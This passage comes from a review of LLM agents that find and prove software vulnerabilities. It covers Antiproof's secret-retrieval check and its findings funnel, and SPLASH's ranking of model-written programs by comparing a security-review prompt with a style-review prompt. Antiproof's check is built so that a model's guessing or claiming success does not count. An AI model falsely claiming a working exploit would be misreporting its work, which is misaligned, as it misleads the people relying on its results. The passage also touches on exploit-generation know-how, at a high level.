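An attack that still works after the patch isn't always a fake, though. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) notes that the patch may be incomplete, or the attack may have hit a different vulnerability. The comparison shows whether the attack demonstrates this particular flaw, but if the attack still works, a person has to investigate why. A newly discovered flaw has no patched version yet, so someone must write a fix before making the comparison.

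*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from the University of California, Berkeley, that works without a patch. It sets a challenge for each thing an attacker might gain. To test whether an attacker can read files, a small trusted program hides a random secret in a file on the target system. A model then attacks over the network, and the trusted program accepts the proof only if the model returns the secret, so guessing or claiming success doesn't help.

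Antiproof's first stage is made to over-report. On two benchmarks it detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, but its detectors raised 32,705 candidates in the process. On 50 widely used projects, the numbers fell at each step:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the detectors | 17,574 |
| Flaw shown in an isolated test | 1,212 |
| Attack shown on a running system | 510 |

Only 2.9% of the candidates led to a working attack. The other 97% are not necessarily false positives, because an attempt can fail even when the flaw is real. Exploiting the flaw may take a chain of several attacks, or the model may have refused to write the attack. On FreeBSD, 180 flaws passed the isolated test, but only three attacks passed the full test.

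Shakevsky and colleagues also don't give a false positive rate for the 510 accepted proofs. They chose 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVE IDs by publication. The accepted proofs should contain far fewer false alarms than the candidates, but each proof is only as reliable as the test system. If a model sets up a configuration that nobody uses, a genuine attack can pose negligible risk.

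Some vulnerabilities are beyond this kind of proof for now:

- Antiproof has no check for cross-site scripting, because the attack runs in the victim's browser, where an attacker may control the code.
- Some systems are hard to reproduce, for instance those that need special hardware or a login from another company.
- A working attack doesn't settle what the developers meant to allow, as with the public profile pages in Semgrep's test and the documented behavior reported to curl.

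Where a proof of exploitability is possible, an attacker role has less effect on false positives, because the trusted program applies the same test however the model was prompted. The role may still lead the model to try more attacks, which costs money.

### Ranking instead of flagging

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help developers choose the safest of several programs that a model has written for the same task. It does this without asking an auditing model for a yes-or-no verdict. It shows the auditing model each finished program under two sets of instructions. One begins "Review this implementation for security vulnerabilities, as an attacker would", and the other asks for a review of readability and style. Both tell the model to copy the program unchanged if nothing needs fixing.

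The model never writes its answer. SPLASH reads off how likely it would be to copy each token (a word or fragment of code) and subtracts:

pressure = log(probability under the style review) − log(probability under the security review)

In one program, a user's text went into `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. The style reviewer gave the next token a 51% chance, while the security reviewer gave it less than 1% because it rated a safer way to read the text as more likely. The pressure is at least ln(0.51 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.9. An odd variable name that both reviewers give a 5% chance scores zero, so the subtraction removes objections unrelated to security.

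SPLASH sets negative values to zero and adds up the pressure within each statement. A program's score is the highest total among its statements, and SPLASH picks the program with the lowest score.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on code from 11 open models, using sets of up to six programs that passed their ordinary tests and included both secure and insecure ones. SPLASH picked a secure program in 74.3% of the sets, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. It did just as well (74.2%) when the same auditing model was asked directly whether each program contained a vulnerability and SPLASH picked the program least likely to get a "yes". That neutral question assigned no role, so the attacker wording and the subtraction did not improve the choice. They did help locate the flaw. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order.

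Ranking programs by suspicion avoids having to set a threshold because only the order matters. Suppose three programs have suspicion scores of 2, 5 and 6, and a tool flags anything above 4. If an alarming prompt adds three points to each, the scores become 5, 8 and 9, and the tool flags all three programs instead of two, but their ranking stays the same. A prompt that raised some scores more than others could still change the order.

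Comparing programs for the same task also removes differences between tasks, which explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure. The results were much weaker when Rahman and colleagues set a threshold across tasks. At a threshold that flagged 12% of secure programs, SPLASH flagged only 32% of insecure ones (a d′ of about 0.7).

A ranking also puts one candidate first even when all of them are insecure. This is common, since 86% of the insecure programs that passed their ordinary tests came from sets with no secure alternative. Someone auditing an existing codebase has no other versions to choose from. They could rank its functions and read the most suspicious first, but they would still have to decide where to stop.
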